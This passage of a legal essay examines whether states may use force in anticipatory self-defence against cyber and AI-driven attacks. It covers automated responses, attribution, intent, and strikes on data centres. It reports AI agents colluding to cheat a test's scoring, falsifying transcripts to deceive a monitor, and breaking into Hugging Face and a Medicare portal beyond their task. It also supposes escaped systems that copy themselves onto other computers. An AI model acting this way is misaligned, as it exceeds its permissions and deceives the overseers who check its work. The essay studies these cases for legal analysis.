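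- The code is ready, but an agent must plug it into equipment inside an American facility. Hayward calls this a close case, because the United States might catch the agent.

His answer to the first case is hard to accept. The Tallinn test, which he quotes, requires the attacker to be "clearly committed" to attacking, and he assumes there is no evidence of this. If access and working code were enough, a state could go to war over any intruder able to do serious damage. The same reasoning would justify bombing any rival whose nuclear missiles were ready to launch.

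Gill and Ducheine demand more evidence. They expect most serious cyber operations to accompany conventional force, as when Israel reportedly disabled Syrian air defences during its 2007 air strike on a nuclear site. A defender facing a combined attack can watch troops, aircraft and communications, and the cyber element makes little difference to the legal analysis. Earlier electronic spying may also help to identify the attacker. Before a purely digital attack, these signs are missing, and a state will rarely know who is preparing it, how large it will be or whether the attacker means to go ahead.

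A defender must identify the attacker because force in self-defence has to be aimed at whoever is responsible, a requirement O'Meara treats as part of necessity. Attackers can route traffic through other people's machines in many countries, so the computer an attack seems to come from may belong to another victim. The defender can trace the traffic back, but Gill and Ducheine point out that its response will no longer be anticipatory by the time it has established who was behind the attack.

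Gill and Ducheine conclude that anticipatory self-defence will be unavailable in many and perhaps most cases of purely digital attack, and that policymakers must accept this. Surprise attacks have succeeded throughout military history, and they see no reason to relax the rules for a new kind. They would focus on security and intelligence instead. Their argument is persuasive for attacks that a country can survive, but harder to make to a government that expects thousands of deaths. They thought an attack on that scale unlikely, partly because so few states and even fewer private groups, if any, could mount one.

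### What AI does to the timeline

Much of the legal writing assumes that expertise is scarce. Hayward, for example, repeats a claim that perhaps ten programmers in the world could have built the mechanism that spread Stuxnet.

AI is making at least part of this work cheaper and faster. The strongest models can now break into simulated company networks and take them over without human help. Such tests cover only part of what an attacker needs to wreck a power station.

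Cheap, autonomous break-ins weaken Hayward's argument about warning. A smaller team working for less time gives an intelligence service fewer people to watch and fewer messages to intercept. A single-use weapon is also less valuable if its owner can quickly make another. More actors become capable of an attack, which makes it harder to identify the attacker by capability. The slowest stage may now be the last, because the attacker still has to learn how a particular plant behaves and test code on similar equipment.

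Under the last window test, less warning seems to favour earlier force, because a defender that waits may get no second chance. But less warning also weakens the defender's evidence of who is preparing the attack and whether they are committed to it. Defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws, and the faster they can do so, the harder it is to show that only force would have worked.

AI could also blur the distinction between a logic bomb and malware that awaits a command. A state might plant an AI agent in a foreign power grid with orders to disable the grid if the agent judges that war is about to break out. This resembles a logic bomb because no human would need to make a further decision. But the trigger now depends on the agent's judgement, and a victim that cannot predict it cannot tell how likely the attack is.

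### Letting a machine decide to respond

When an attack takes seconds, no minister can approve the response in time, so a government may be tempted to automate the decision. This is unobjectionable for some responses, such as blocking traffic at home, where a mistake causes inconvenience. But wrongly destroying computers abroad may be a use of force against a state that did nothing. O'Meara notes that automated defences that are more than passive face the problem of identifying the attacker.

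False alarms are a problem even for an accurate detector, because real attacks are rare. Suppose a country's sensors produce 100,000 alerts, of which 100 concern real attacks. Suppose also that an AI detector catches 95 per cent of the real attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other alerts.

- Real attacks: 100, of which the detector catches 95.
- Other alerts: 99,900, of which it wrongly flags 999.
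- Share of alarms that are real: 95 ÷ (95 + 999), or about 9 per cent.

A system that struck back at every alarm would be wrong more than ten times for each time it was right. Even if the system's false-alarm rate fell to 0.1 per cent, only about 49 per cent of alarms would be real. And attacks grave enough to justify self-defence must be far rarer than 1 alert in 1,000. When Hayward wrote in 2017, the international community had not publicly and unambiguously treated any cyber incident as an armed attack.

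If a second detector of the same accuracy examined the 1,094 alarms, and its errors were independent of the first one's, it would confirm about 90 real attacks and 10 false alarms, so about 90 per cent of the confirmed alarms would be real. This is a good reason to take time to deliberate, even when there seems to be no time. But two programs reading the same forged traffic may make the same mistake, so a telephone call to the other government could be more useful than a second program.

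Roscini argues that an AI system must give the grounds for its conclusion, not just report a 90 per cent likelihood of attack. Otherwise nobody can review the decision, even though the ICJ has said that the requirement of necessity is "strict and objective" and leaves no room for discretion.

Roscini accepts that AI could help a government detect threats, compare peaceful options and estimate the damage a response would do, but he doubts that it can apply the law by itself. A speed limit is easy to program because a car is either over it or not. Necessity requires someone to judge whether any reasonable alternative remains, and proportionality requires weighing things as different as stopping an attack and sparing civilians. He also cites a 2019 Red Cross report to argue that AI systems cannot grasp the meaning of concepts or reason abstractly. This last claim is out of date. Current language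 models can produce arguments about how a legal standard applies to a set of facts, and the standard can be given to them in ordinary words rather than code.

His other objections have held up better. States have suffered relatively few armed attacks since 1945, in very different circumstances, so a system would have little to train on and there would be no good way to measure its error rate. An enemy can corrupt the training data or make an attack seem to come from an innocent country. The situation may also change after the machine has acted, for instance if the Security Council takes effective measures, so Roscini insists that a human must be able to interrupt the response.

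Requiring a human to approve the decision is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because people tend to defer to a machine's advice, especially if they have little time and cannot check the data. Roscini warns that the human may approve whatever the system recommends. He contrasts this with an officer on a Soviet submarine in 1962. American depth charges were exploding nearby and the captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but the officer was not convinced that war had begun and refused his consent. War had not begun, although the evidence in front of him suggested that it had.

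Francis Grimal and Michael Pollard argued the opposite in a 2022 article that Roscini discusses. They said that if AI can predict attacks better than people can, the law should allow states to act earlier. In their view, where a system has calculated every move and every outcome, pre-emption would serve the greater good because it could prevent a war and its civilian deaths. Their argument has some merit, since one reason to require an attack to be imminent is that more distant attacks are hard to predict, and a reliable forecast would weaken that reason.

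Roscini replies that Grimal and Pollard confuse a probability with a certainty. Unlike chess, which has two players and a fixed set of moves, a conflict between states involves politics, economics and the psychology of people who can change their minds. He imagines a system which calculates that an erratic leader will eventually invade a neighbour. Removing the leader now would punish a state that has not yet broken the ban on force. Even a perfect forecast would not establish necessity, because a state that predicts an attack a year ahead has a year to prevent it peacefully. Better predictions give it more time to show them to the Security Council or to the leader himself. Grimal and Pollard's argument is therefore weakest for distant attacks, where it would change the law most.

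The law is unsettled on whether a state breaches the ban on force when its machine strikes the wrong country by mistake. Suppose a defensive system mistakes a power grid fault for a foreign attack and destroys a neighbour's control computers, causing deaths, though its government never meant to attack anyone. Most commentators hold that a state breaches the ban only if it intends to use force against the victim. *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force* argues instead, based on state practice, that responsibility is objective, in which case the lack of intent would not excuse the government.

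A separate question is whether a state may plead that it honestly but mistakenly believed it was under attack. In 1988 the crew of an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States suggested that such a mistake need not make it legally responsible, and several other governments seemed to agree. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic has tentatively accepted this defence for on-the-spot reactions, provided the mistake was both honest and objectively reasonable.

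That defence is harder to apply to a program than to a frightened crew, because a government that delegates the decision holds no belief, honest or otherwise, at the moment of the strike. A court would have to examine the government's earlier decision to deploy the system. It could ask how the government had tested the system, whether it had tried to deceive the system with forged traffic, and what false-alarm rate it had accepted. If someone had hacked the system, the government might plead *force majeure*, which excuses a state when an irresistible or unforeseen event beyond its control makes it impossible to comply with the law. But a state cannot rely on that excuse if it assumed the risk of the event, and a government that connects a weapon to an AI system has good reason to expect hacking attempts.

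## Whether an AI system can commit an armed attack

Self-defence is a response to an armed attack, which must have an attacker. A state that wants to use force against a foreign AI system before the system does harm therefore has to say whose attack it expects. That is easy if an army launched the system, but much harder if the system is doing something its owners never asked for.

An AI system has no legal personality under international law. It cannot owe or breach a duty, so lawyers look for a state or non-state actor responsible for what it does.

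### Whose attack it is

The rules of *attribution* determine which conduct counts as a state's own. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set them out in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. A state is responsible for what its organs do, including its armed forces and intelligence agencies, even when officials exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, concludes that a government that deploys an AI system takes responsibility for the reasonably foreseeable consequences. The law attributes the decision to deploy the system to the state, so a government cannot avoid responsibility by saying that the software did not follow instructions.

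A private company's conduct normally counts as a state's only if the company was exercising public powers that the state had given it, if it acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopted the conduct as its own. Control is hard to prove. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ would not attribute the contras' abuses to the United States, their sponsor, without proof that it had effective control over the operations concerned. By that standard, licensing an AI developer or subsidising its data centre does not by itself make a government the attacker. The government may have broken a separate duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm other states, but breaking that duty is not the same as committing an attack.

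Adoption could matter more for AI. After Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the ICJ held that the occupation became Iran's own act once the government had endorsed it and decided to continue it. A government would be in much the same position if it learned that a local company's AI agents were disabling a rival state's power grid and publicly declared that they should carry on.

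The user of a system may also have no connection with the company that built it. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) describes a case that the American AI company Anthropic reported in November 2025. A group that Anthropic believed China sponsored had manipulated Anthropic's coding tool into breaking into technology companies, banks and government agencies. If China directed the group, the operation was China's, even though an American company supplied the AI. The operation was espionage, not an armed attack, but a defender that considered only who built the model would have wrongly blamed the United States.

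Sometimes nobody directs the system. If a state agency launched it, the state is still responsible for launching it. If a company launched it and the system then went beyond its task, the company is a non-state actor behind the attack, but it did not decide to attack anybody. The hardest case is a system that has copied itself onto stolen or rented computers and that nobody controls any longer.

### Self-defence when no state has attacked

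It is disputed whether a non-state actor, such as a company or group behind an AI system, can commit an armed attack. The ICJ's 2004 opinion on Israel's wall suggested that it cannot, but Judge Rosalyn Higgins objected that Article 51 does not specify who must carry out the attack.

The opposing argument is that Article 51 is an exception to a ban on force between states, so it should excuse force only against a state that has itself attacked.

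Even if Higgins is right, her view does not obviously cover AI. The state practice that supports it concerns organisations such as Al Qaeda and Islamic State, whose leaders chose to attack, whereas a company whose product malfunctions has not chosen to attack anyone.

Article 51 requires only that an armed attack "occurs", so its wording could in theory cover a system that nobody controls. But the drafters' silence about the attacker is weak evidence that they meant to include attacks that nobody directs, and no state practice supports that reading. A government could instead treat the runaway system as a disaster, like an epidemic crossing borders. It would then need the host state's consent, a Security Council decision or the separate plea of necessity. The Council responded to such a disaster in 2014, when it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a "threat to the peace".

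### Does an armed attack have to be intended?

In 2026 the legal scholar Johnston argued that AI changes little about the definition of an armed attack. The law on resorting to force applies regardless of how or why someone decided to use force, and the definition does not require fault or intention. So it does not matter whether a human or a machine started the operation, or whether either was mistaken. Using AI also does not make an operation graver in itself, since gravity depends on scale and effects. Johnston accepts that lawyers need to consider what imminence means for AI, but expects the general rules on attribution to settle many of the other questions.

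The purpose of self-defence supports this view. People under bombardment are in the same danger whether or not a neighbouring government meant to bombard them. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts reached the same conclusion about a spying operation that unexpectedly wrecks critical infrastructure, although they thought the victim would struggle to show that a forceful response was necessary.

The case law gives Johnston less support. In *Oil Platforms*, the ICJ remarked that nobody had shown that a mine which hit an American-flagged tanker was laid with "the specific intention of harming that ship". Since Iran and Iraq were already at war in those waters, the judges may only have been asking whether the United States was the target. But they are unlikely to have mentioned intention if they thought it irrelevant.

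Johnston's view also depends logically on whether the ban on force requires intent. An armed attack is the gravest form of the use of force. If the ban covers only intended force, a state that kills thousands of people by accident has not used force in the legal sense, and so cannot have committed an armed attack either.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force*, Russell Buchan argues against the majority view that a breach of the prohibition requires intention. Specialists who go into detail generally mean an intention to use force against the particular state that was hit. On that view, a state does not breach the prohibition if it aims at one country and hits another, or if it means only to spy and accidentally destroys a network.

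These specialists rely heavily on an incident in May 1999, when an American aircraft using an outdated map bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. China protested but did not expressly accuse the United States of breaching the ban on force. Buchan notes that China condemned the bombing "whether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq called it a violation of the UN Charter. He infers that these governments thought intention irrelevant. The inference is possible but not strong, since none of the three governments cited Article 2(4).

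His better evidence comes from recent government statements on cyber operations, none of which makes intention a condition. The United States has listed intent as one factor among several. Australia and New Zealand count effects that are "intended or reasonably expected", and the African Union counts "expected" ones. Someone who thinks intention is necessary could still reply that these statements were written to address which effects count once a state has chosen to launch a hostile operation, not to address accidents.

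Buchan relies on causation rather than intention, and his test has two parts. The harm must not have happened but for the state's conduct, and a reasonable state in the same position must have been able to foresee it in the ordinary course of events. This is stricter than negligence, because a state that took every reasonable precaution is still responsible for harm it should have foreseen. If a surveillance drone crashes into a village during a storm, the state that sent it has used force if forecasters had predicted the storm, but not if the storm was a freak event. A state that deploys an AI system without adequate testing can foresee almost any resulting harm, and is therefore responsible for almost all of it.

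### A spying operation that kills by mistake

Suppose State A's intelligence agency sends an AI agent into the computers of State B's water company to copy documents. To avoid detection, the agent switches off an alarm. A treatment plant then releases a toxic dose of chemicals, and 2,000 people die. The agency is an organ of State A, so attribution is simple. The views differ on what State A has done:

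- If the ban requires intention, State A has not used force, because it meant only to spy.
- On Buchan's view, State A has used force if it had barely tested the agent, since a reasonable state would have foreseen that it might do damage.
- Also on Buchan's view, State A has not used force if it had tested the agent thoroughly and nobody could have foreseen the failure.
- On Johnston's view, State A's purpose and its mistake are both irrelevant. With 2,000 people dead, the scale and effects are those of an armed attack.

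Johnston and Buchan agree about the badly tested agent but seem to disagree about the unforeseeable failure. On a simple reading of Johnston, such a failure would be an armed attack but not a use of force, which cannot be right if an armed attack is the gravest form of the use of force. The sensible fix is to add Buchan's causation test to Johnston's definition, so that a state's unforeseeable accidents count as neither.

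Intention still affects what State B may do next. An enemy that meant to kill would probably try again, so State B could more easily show that it needed to act. If State A never meant to hurt anyone, apologises and shuts the agent down, there is nothing left to stop, and bombing State A's intelligence headquarters would be an unlawful reprisal. But if the agent is already inside a dozen other waterworks and State A cannot or will not recall it, destroying the computers it runs on might be necessary, even though the harm was unintended.

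If a private company had sent the agent to copy the documents and the same deaths had followed, State A would not be the attacker. State B would have to rely on the disputed right of self-defence against non-state actors and argue that it extends to a company that attacked by accident.

### The problem of the day before

Now suppose State B's engineers discover the danger a day before the poisoning. Johnston and Buchan both judge an operation largely by its effects, but this one has not had any yet. The tests of imminence rely instead on facts about the attacker. Under the last window test, the attacker must be "clearly committed" to an armed attack, and one of Bethlehem's footnotes defines threatening conduct partly by the actor's intent. State A neither intends nor is committed to poisoning anyone. State B therefore could not call the poisoning an imminent armed attack the day before, even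 though it could call it an armed attack once it had happened.

One solution is to treat intention as evidence that an attack will happen. A defender needs some such evidence before the attack, and a human enemy's decision to attack is usually the best available. Anything else that predicts the attack equally well should also suffice. Webster's formula gives this reading some support, because it concerns the defender's necessity and does not mention the attacker's state of mind.

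The other possibility is that an attack differs from a hazard partly because it is intended. If a neighbour's badly maintained dam is about to collapse and flood a city, nobody would say that an armed attack is imminent, however certain the collapse. If intention were not required, states might be able to invoke self-defence against dangerous industries of every kind. Buchan's account limits this somewhat, because armed force requires a weapon. But the ICJ has said that any weapon qualifies, and it is unclear whether a spying program that is about to kill people by accident is a weapon.

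Under both readings, the practical advice for State B is to warn State A. If State A then stops the agent, the danger is over. If it leaves the agent running despite knowing that deaths are virtually certain, it can no longer call them an accident, and its decision can supply the missing evidence of commitment. Buchan notes that such knowledge can count as hostile intent even if the state did not want the result. A warning cannot help if there is no time to give one or if nobody controls the system.

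### Logs, stated plans and test results

A defender in that position might look for evidence of commitment in the system itself, because AI agents often write out their reasoning before they act and the computers they run on record what they do. Events at OpenAI give some idea of how useful such records would be.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit known flaws in software. It meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructed the events from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents were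 mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, so that they could cheat on tasks that were often impossible. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned task.

The agents had written down their target and reasons and assigned work to each other. This is better evidence than a government usually has about a foreign leader. If a state obtained similar records of agents preparing to shut down its power grid, and could see them taking the first steps, it would be odd to reject that evidence because the planners were not human.

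But the records were not fully reliable. The agents developed a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, to deceive the program that they thought would check their transcripts. METR found such falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. Those it noticed were small tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. An enemy could also forge a log to make an innocent country's system look dangerous.

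The plan also formed quickly. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, and by the afternoon of 11 July another was running its own code on the company's servers. A log from 9 July would have shown much scheming against the test but no settled plan to attack Hugging Face. An accurate record can therefore be out of date within a day, and a foreign government would probably not have it in time. The investigators needed six days at OpenAI, with the company's help, and published their findings more than six weeks after the attack.

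Stated plans are weaker evidence than logs of actions. The agents worked on several schemes that never succeeded, including one to replace the software they had to break into with an easier version. A system may also describe an attack because someone asked it for a story, or because it is being tested. But the agents did act on some of their plans. Once one had found a promising way into Hugging Face, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the message board joined in.

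Engineers can test an AI system in the same crisis a thousand times, which nobody can do with a foreign president. If the system shut down the power grid in 950 of 1,000 realistic trials, that result would be a firmer basis for a prediction than most intelligence reports.

The trials would still show only how the system tends to behave in a certain kind of situation, not that the situation is about to arise. AI systems can also behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those of their training. A defender would need access to the system to run the trials, and even METR could not run its own experiments on the main model behind the attack. A tendency to attack is closer to a government's known hostility than to an order to fire, and hostility alone has never been enough to justify self-defence.

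The best case for a substitute would combine tests showing that the system usually carries out such attacks, a current log of a plan against a particular target, and signs that the system has begun to carry it out. That is close to showing that the attack is under way. Neither test results alone nor proof that a state deployed its system carelessly would be enough. Buchan's foreseeability test is a reasonable way to assign responsibility after harm occurs. If states also used it to judge imminence, they could use force against any country that ran poorly tested software.

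### Hugging Face and Medicare

The two best-documented cases in 2026 of AI agents breaking into outside systems on their own initiative both involved OpenAI, and neither came close to an armed attack.

At Hugging Face, the agents uploaded malicious datasets, ran their own code on the company's servers and moved deeper into its network. METR did not assess the full extent of the breach, but its account describes none of the deaths, destroyed equipment or collapse of essential services that would give a cyber operation the scale and effects of a military strike. There was also no foreign attacker, because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States. The affair was a matter for the police. According to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI noticed the break-in only well after the threat had been contained and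 the FBI alerted.

The Australian case did cross a border. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. By OpenAI's account, it read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created one small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, deleted data or kept its access.

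SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an AI agent had "infiltrated" a government website, and that he told OpenAI's chief executive of Australia's "extreme concern". A later government release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), referred to "a rogue AI agent". Both statements describe a break-in, though in strong terms. Australia's response was also domestic. The government ordered a review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations, including that it consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents and options for a new criminal offence of "failure to prevent". It also plans a safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Australia openly accepts the last window test, so its choice of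 remedies suggests it thought the breach was far from an armed attack.

The breach would fail the gravity test even under a generous definition of force. A growing number of states accept that a cyber operation can be a use of force without causing physical damage, if it disables computers or deletes data on a scale comparable to a conventional attack. The agent did neither. It read files without permission, which is only espionage. Several small intrusions of this kind would still fail the test when added together, because none of them causes the kind of harm it requires.

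Australia could not have relied on imminence either, because OpenAI did not tell the government about the breach until 10 September, 83 days after it happened, and nobody read its email until the next day.

Suppose the same agent had broken into the controls of a hospital's oxygen supply and killed hundreds of patients. The harm might be grave enough to count as an armed attack, but the agent would still belong to a private company that had asked it to research medical spending. No one has suggested that the American government directed it. To claim self-defence, Australia would have to argue that a non-state actor can commit an armed attack without meaning to, and that the United States, a close ally with working courts and police, was unwilling or unable to have the agent switched off.

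## Acting against AI infrastructure before harm: four cases

A state that fears an AI system running abroad could get a cloud company to suspend the system's accounts, send malware to ruin the hardware, or fire a missile at the building that houses it. Only action that amounts to force needs to be justified as self-defence, so the government's lawyers have to decide whether the planned action is force before they ask whether an attack is imminent.

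### Does the action count as force?

A missile strike that destroys a data centre is a use of force on any view. Whether a cyber operation is one depends on its effects, and Schmitt and Pakkam report wide agreement that it is if it seriously harms people or extensively damages objects. Malware that switched off a data centre's cooling and let the heat ruin ten thousand AI chips would therefore be a use of force, as a bomb that ruined the same chips would be. Burning out a single server probably wouldn't be, but states have not said how many machines an operation must damage to qualify.

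An operation that stops computers without breaking them is harder to classify. Hackers might lock the operators out for three days, or delete the AI model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Ireland, Italy and Singapore accept that loss of function alone can make a cyber operation an armed attack, and therefore also a use of force, if the disruption is serious enough. France excludes effects that are limited or reversible. Under these views, a three-day lockout at a data centre that only trains AI models is probably not a use of force, because nobody's power or medical care depends on it.

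Permanently deleting an AI model's weights could cost a company billions, but the law is unsettled on whether economic harm of this kind counts as a use of force. Norway says that digital sabotage with widespread economic effects may qualify, and the Netherlands does not rule it out. Some governments also attach growing importance to the computers themselves. A British government plan describes AI computing infrastructure as "critical strategic assets" (cited in Kurosaki 2026, *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*). A state that sees its data centres this way is more likely to call an attack on them a use of force.

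Suspending accounts is the mildest option. Suppose a government orders a cloud company on its own territory to cut off a foreign AI developer. The AI system stops, but the hardware is undamaged and the company can restore service the next day. This resembles an economic sanction, and Schmitt and Pakkam find overwhelming agreement that sanctions are not force, at least unless they cause illness or death. The government would therefore need to check what else runs on the account, because suspending it could kill people if a hospital depends on it.

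A measure does not become force just because it is meant to weaken another state's military. In the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), the retired Royal Air Force lawyer William Boothby considers a state that takes non-forceful steps to prevent another from using AI-enabled force against it. He concludes that those steps are not in themselves a use of force if third states suffer no harm. Because he assumes that the steps are non-forceful, his example does not help classify doubtful ones, such as deleting a model's weights.

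Action short of force can still break other rules. Suppose government hackers log in to a foreign data centre with a stolen password and pause an AI system. According to Kurosaki, France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised entry violates the host state's sovereignty. Most Western states and Japan would ask whether the hackers caused damage, stopped something from working or interfered with a government function. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided committing itself. A state can excuse a breach of sovereignty more easily than a breach of the ban on force, because it may be able to rely on countermeasures, which must not involve force.

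A government that classifies its own action wrongly can give the host state the right to respond with force. This happens if ruining the chips is grave enough to be an armed attack and self-defence does not justify it.

In the four cases below, State B is considering a strike on computers in State A that would count as force. The verdicts on the first three cases apply the tests and are not taken from published opinions. Two lawyers have published a view on a question similar to the fourth case, which concerns a model still in training.

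### An order to black out the grid tonight

State A's army runs an AI system from its own data centre. The army's commanders order the system to disable State B's power grid that night, and State B obtains a copy of the order.

An hour-long outage would not be an armed attack. Norway says that severely disabling a state's critical infrastructure may be one, while the Netherlands notes that states disagree about cyberattacks that cause no deaths or physical damage. An outage that engineers expect to last a week in midwinter and kill several hundred people should be grave enough for both governments.

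State A is clearly the attacker, because an army's conduct is the state's own even if software carried out the individual action, as *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) notes. The order also proves that State A had committed to the attack, and defenders usually lack such proof before a cyberattack.

On the restrictive view, State B has to wait until the attack begins, but it is not obvious when an attack by an AI system begins. If the system has its order and needs no further human decision, giving the order is rather like launching a missile, and Dinstein's idea of interceptive self-defence might let State B act at once. If a commander still has to confirm the order at midnight, the attack has not begun, and the system is more like a bomber waiting on a runway.

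The other tests are easier to satisfy. An attack due tonight is close enough for the Caroline standard, provided State B uses the remaining hours to try every other option. Under the last window test, State B may have to wait until the evening if a strike would still work then. Bethlehem's factors also favour State B, if they apply to attacks by states.

State B still has to show that nothing milder would work. Its engineers might disconnect the grid's control systems from outside networks and run the grid by hand. It could tell State A that it has seen the order, which might persuade State A to give up, or to attack immediately. O'Meara adds that a state may not use force if an active cyber defence that falls short of force would stop the attack. So if State B's hackers can cut the link between the AI system and the grid without damaging anything, State B is not allowed to fire the missile.

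State A's army may also have a backup site that could take over within minutes, in which case bombing the main site alone would not prevent the blackout. But because State A is the attacker, State B may strike any military target connected with the attack, including the backup. If disconnection would fail and the strikes would succeed, State B has a good claim under every test except the restrictive view.

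### An escaped system and a silent host state

An AI system has escaped from a company in State A and is running on rented computers in a commercial data centre there. Within an hour it will reach the controls of hospitals and the power grid in State B. State A does not answer State B's calls.

An AI system that reaches the controls may not use them to hurt people. The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal, for example, read some files and left a small test file. State B therefore needs evidence of what the system will do once it gets in. Suppose the system's logs contain a plan to switch off the equipment, and doctors expect that this would kill hundreds of patients.

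The harm would be grave enough, but it is hard to say whose attack it is. State A did not direct the system, the company did not intend this, and the system is not a legal person. Schmitt and Pakkam report that Brazil and the African Union allow self-defence only against an attack for which a state is responsible. France takes the same view, with an awkward exception for its operations against Islamic State. The United States, Germany and Denmark accept self-defence against non-state actors.

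Supporters of a wider right of self-defence would also have to extend it to cover State B's case. *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors* argues that a state may use force on another state's territory against a non-state actor that has carried out an armed attack. State B would need to extend that argument to a company that has not yet attacked, and then to one that never meant to attack. Each extension is arguable, but a claim that needs both is weak.

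State B can most easily meet the timing requirement, because one hour leaves no room for diplomacy and State B is about to lose its chance to act. But the last window test also requires a committed attacker, and the only possible evidence of commitment here is the system's plan. No government has said that a machine's plan is enough to show commitment.

State A's silence does not prove that it is unwilling or unable to help. In a 2014 submission to a group of experts at the UN, the United States said that a victim must make a "reasonable, good faith effort" to obtain the host state's consent before using force. Three unanswered calls to a foreign ministry at four in the morning would hardly meet that standard if State B had not also tried State A's cyber emergency centre, its military hotline or State B's own embassy there. If all of these fail, State A does appear unable to act within the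 hour, even if it could easily have dealt with the system a few hours later. France and Brazil reject the unwilling or unable doctrine altogether, so in their view State A's silence does not affect whether State B may use force.

State B can also call people outside the government. The cloud company can suspend the system's account in minutes, and the developer may know how to stop it. The hospitals can disconnect their equipment from the network. State B must try these options while it tries to reach State A, because if one of them works, force is unnecessary.

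A missile might not arrive in time anyway. Cruise missiles typically fly at about 900 kilometres an hour, so if State B spends forty minutes on the telephone, the remaining twenty are only enough to hit targets within 300 kilometres of its launchers. A cyber operation would be faster. If it froze the system without damaging the computers, it would also be much easier to justify legally than a strike, because it would probably not be force and State B would not have to prove that an armed attack was coming.

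### Copies on other computers

An escaped system may have copied itself to other data centres. Force is necessary only if it helps to stop the attack, so a strike may be unlawful if it leaves working copies elsewhere.

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes this as the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centres. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon expected the physical damage to make recovery slow, but *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) described the disruption to services as localised and limited. Amazon spreads its work over many sites, and others can usually take over when one fails, although losing several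 in the same area could leave too little capacity. The strikes took place during a war, so they are not a precedent for striking first. They are, however, good evidence that a strike can badly damage a data centre with little effect on the software that ran there.

Whether partial success is enough depends on how the attack works. Suppose five equal data centres run the escaped system, and it needs all their computing power to attack hundreds of hospitals at once. Destroying four would remove 80 per cent of that computing power and might save many lives. Self-defence does not require complete success, so State B could reasonably call those strikes necessary.

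If any one copy can send the command that switches off the grid, State B has to destroy all five. If each strike has a 90 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. With ten sites it falls to about 35 per cent. If there is another site that State B does not know about, it has no chance of stopping the attack.

State B also needs a separate justification for each country in which it uses force. It may not bomb the servers running a copy in State C if State C's police are about to switch that copy off. But if the police fail, bombing State A may have been pointless. UNIDIR warns that cloud computing spread across neutral states could draw countries far from the fighting into a war, and a government trying to destroy an AI system's copies would likewise be tempted to use force in such countries.

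Backups matter less under the law of armed conflict, which applies once fighting has begun. That law allows an attack on an object that contributes effectively to military action if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. In UNIDIR's view, the attacker should assess that advantage without regard to backups. The Swiss foundation ICT4Peace points out in *Bombing Clouds* (2026) that a commercial data centre is not obviously a military object. Military use can make it one, however, so the same building could be a lawful target during a war but an unlawful one for a first strike, because its backups would keep the adversary's attack going.

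An ordinary strike may not be able to stop an AI system that has already spread widely. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research institute, in which participants played senior US officials during a massive cyberattack. About a week into the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. Many participants thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. These were opinions about an invented scenario, but a supporter of the last window test could use them to argue for striking before the system first spreads beyond its original site. However, a government would usually have the least evidence of an attack at that point.

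Vermeer, who worked on that study, has separately explored three ways to fight a rogue AI system that has spread around the world. One is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which a nuclear explosion can produce and which damages electronics over a large area. The others are shutting down the global internet and deploying specialised AI tools against the system. He examined these as technical options and did not assess their legality. A pulse or an internet shutdown would harm people in countries that had nothing to do with the attack, and O'Meara counts such harm against a response's proportionality. If the AI tools copied themselves onto other people's computers, his objection that a state cannot aim computer worms solely at the attacker would also apply.

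### A host state that asks for six hours

Now suppose State A answers the telephone. Its engineers are already shutting down the escaped system, but they need six hours to finish, and the system will still reach the hospitals and the grid within one hour.

O'Meara writes that if the host state acts effectively against the threat, alone or with the victim's help, force is on the face of it unnecessary. A six-hour shutdown is too slow to save a patient who will die in two hours, so the need for force depends on whether State B can protect itself until State A finishes. If the hospitals can switch to manual controls and the grid operator can disconnect its systems for that long, force is unnecessary and State B may not strike under any of the tests.

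State A might also start by cutting the data centre's outside connections, which may take only minutes even if finding and deleting every copy takes six hours. State A could also let State B's engineers help, or consent to an operation by State B against the system. With valid consent, State B does not need to argue self-defence. Two neighbours could agree on this before any crisis, since Bethlehem accepts consent that a host state gives in general terms.

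A missile could make matters worse by killing the engineers who are shutting the system down and destroying the records of where its copies are.

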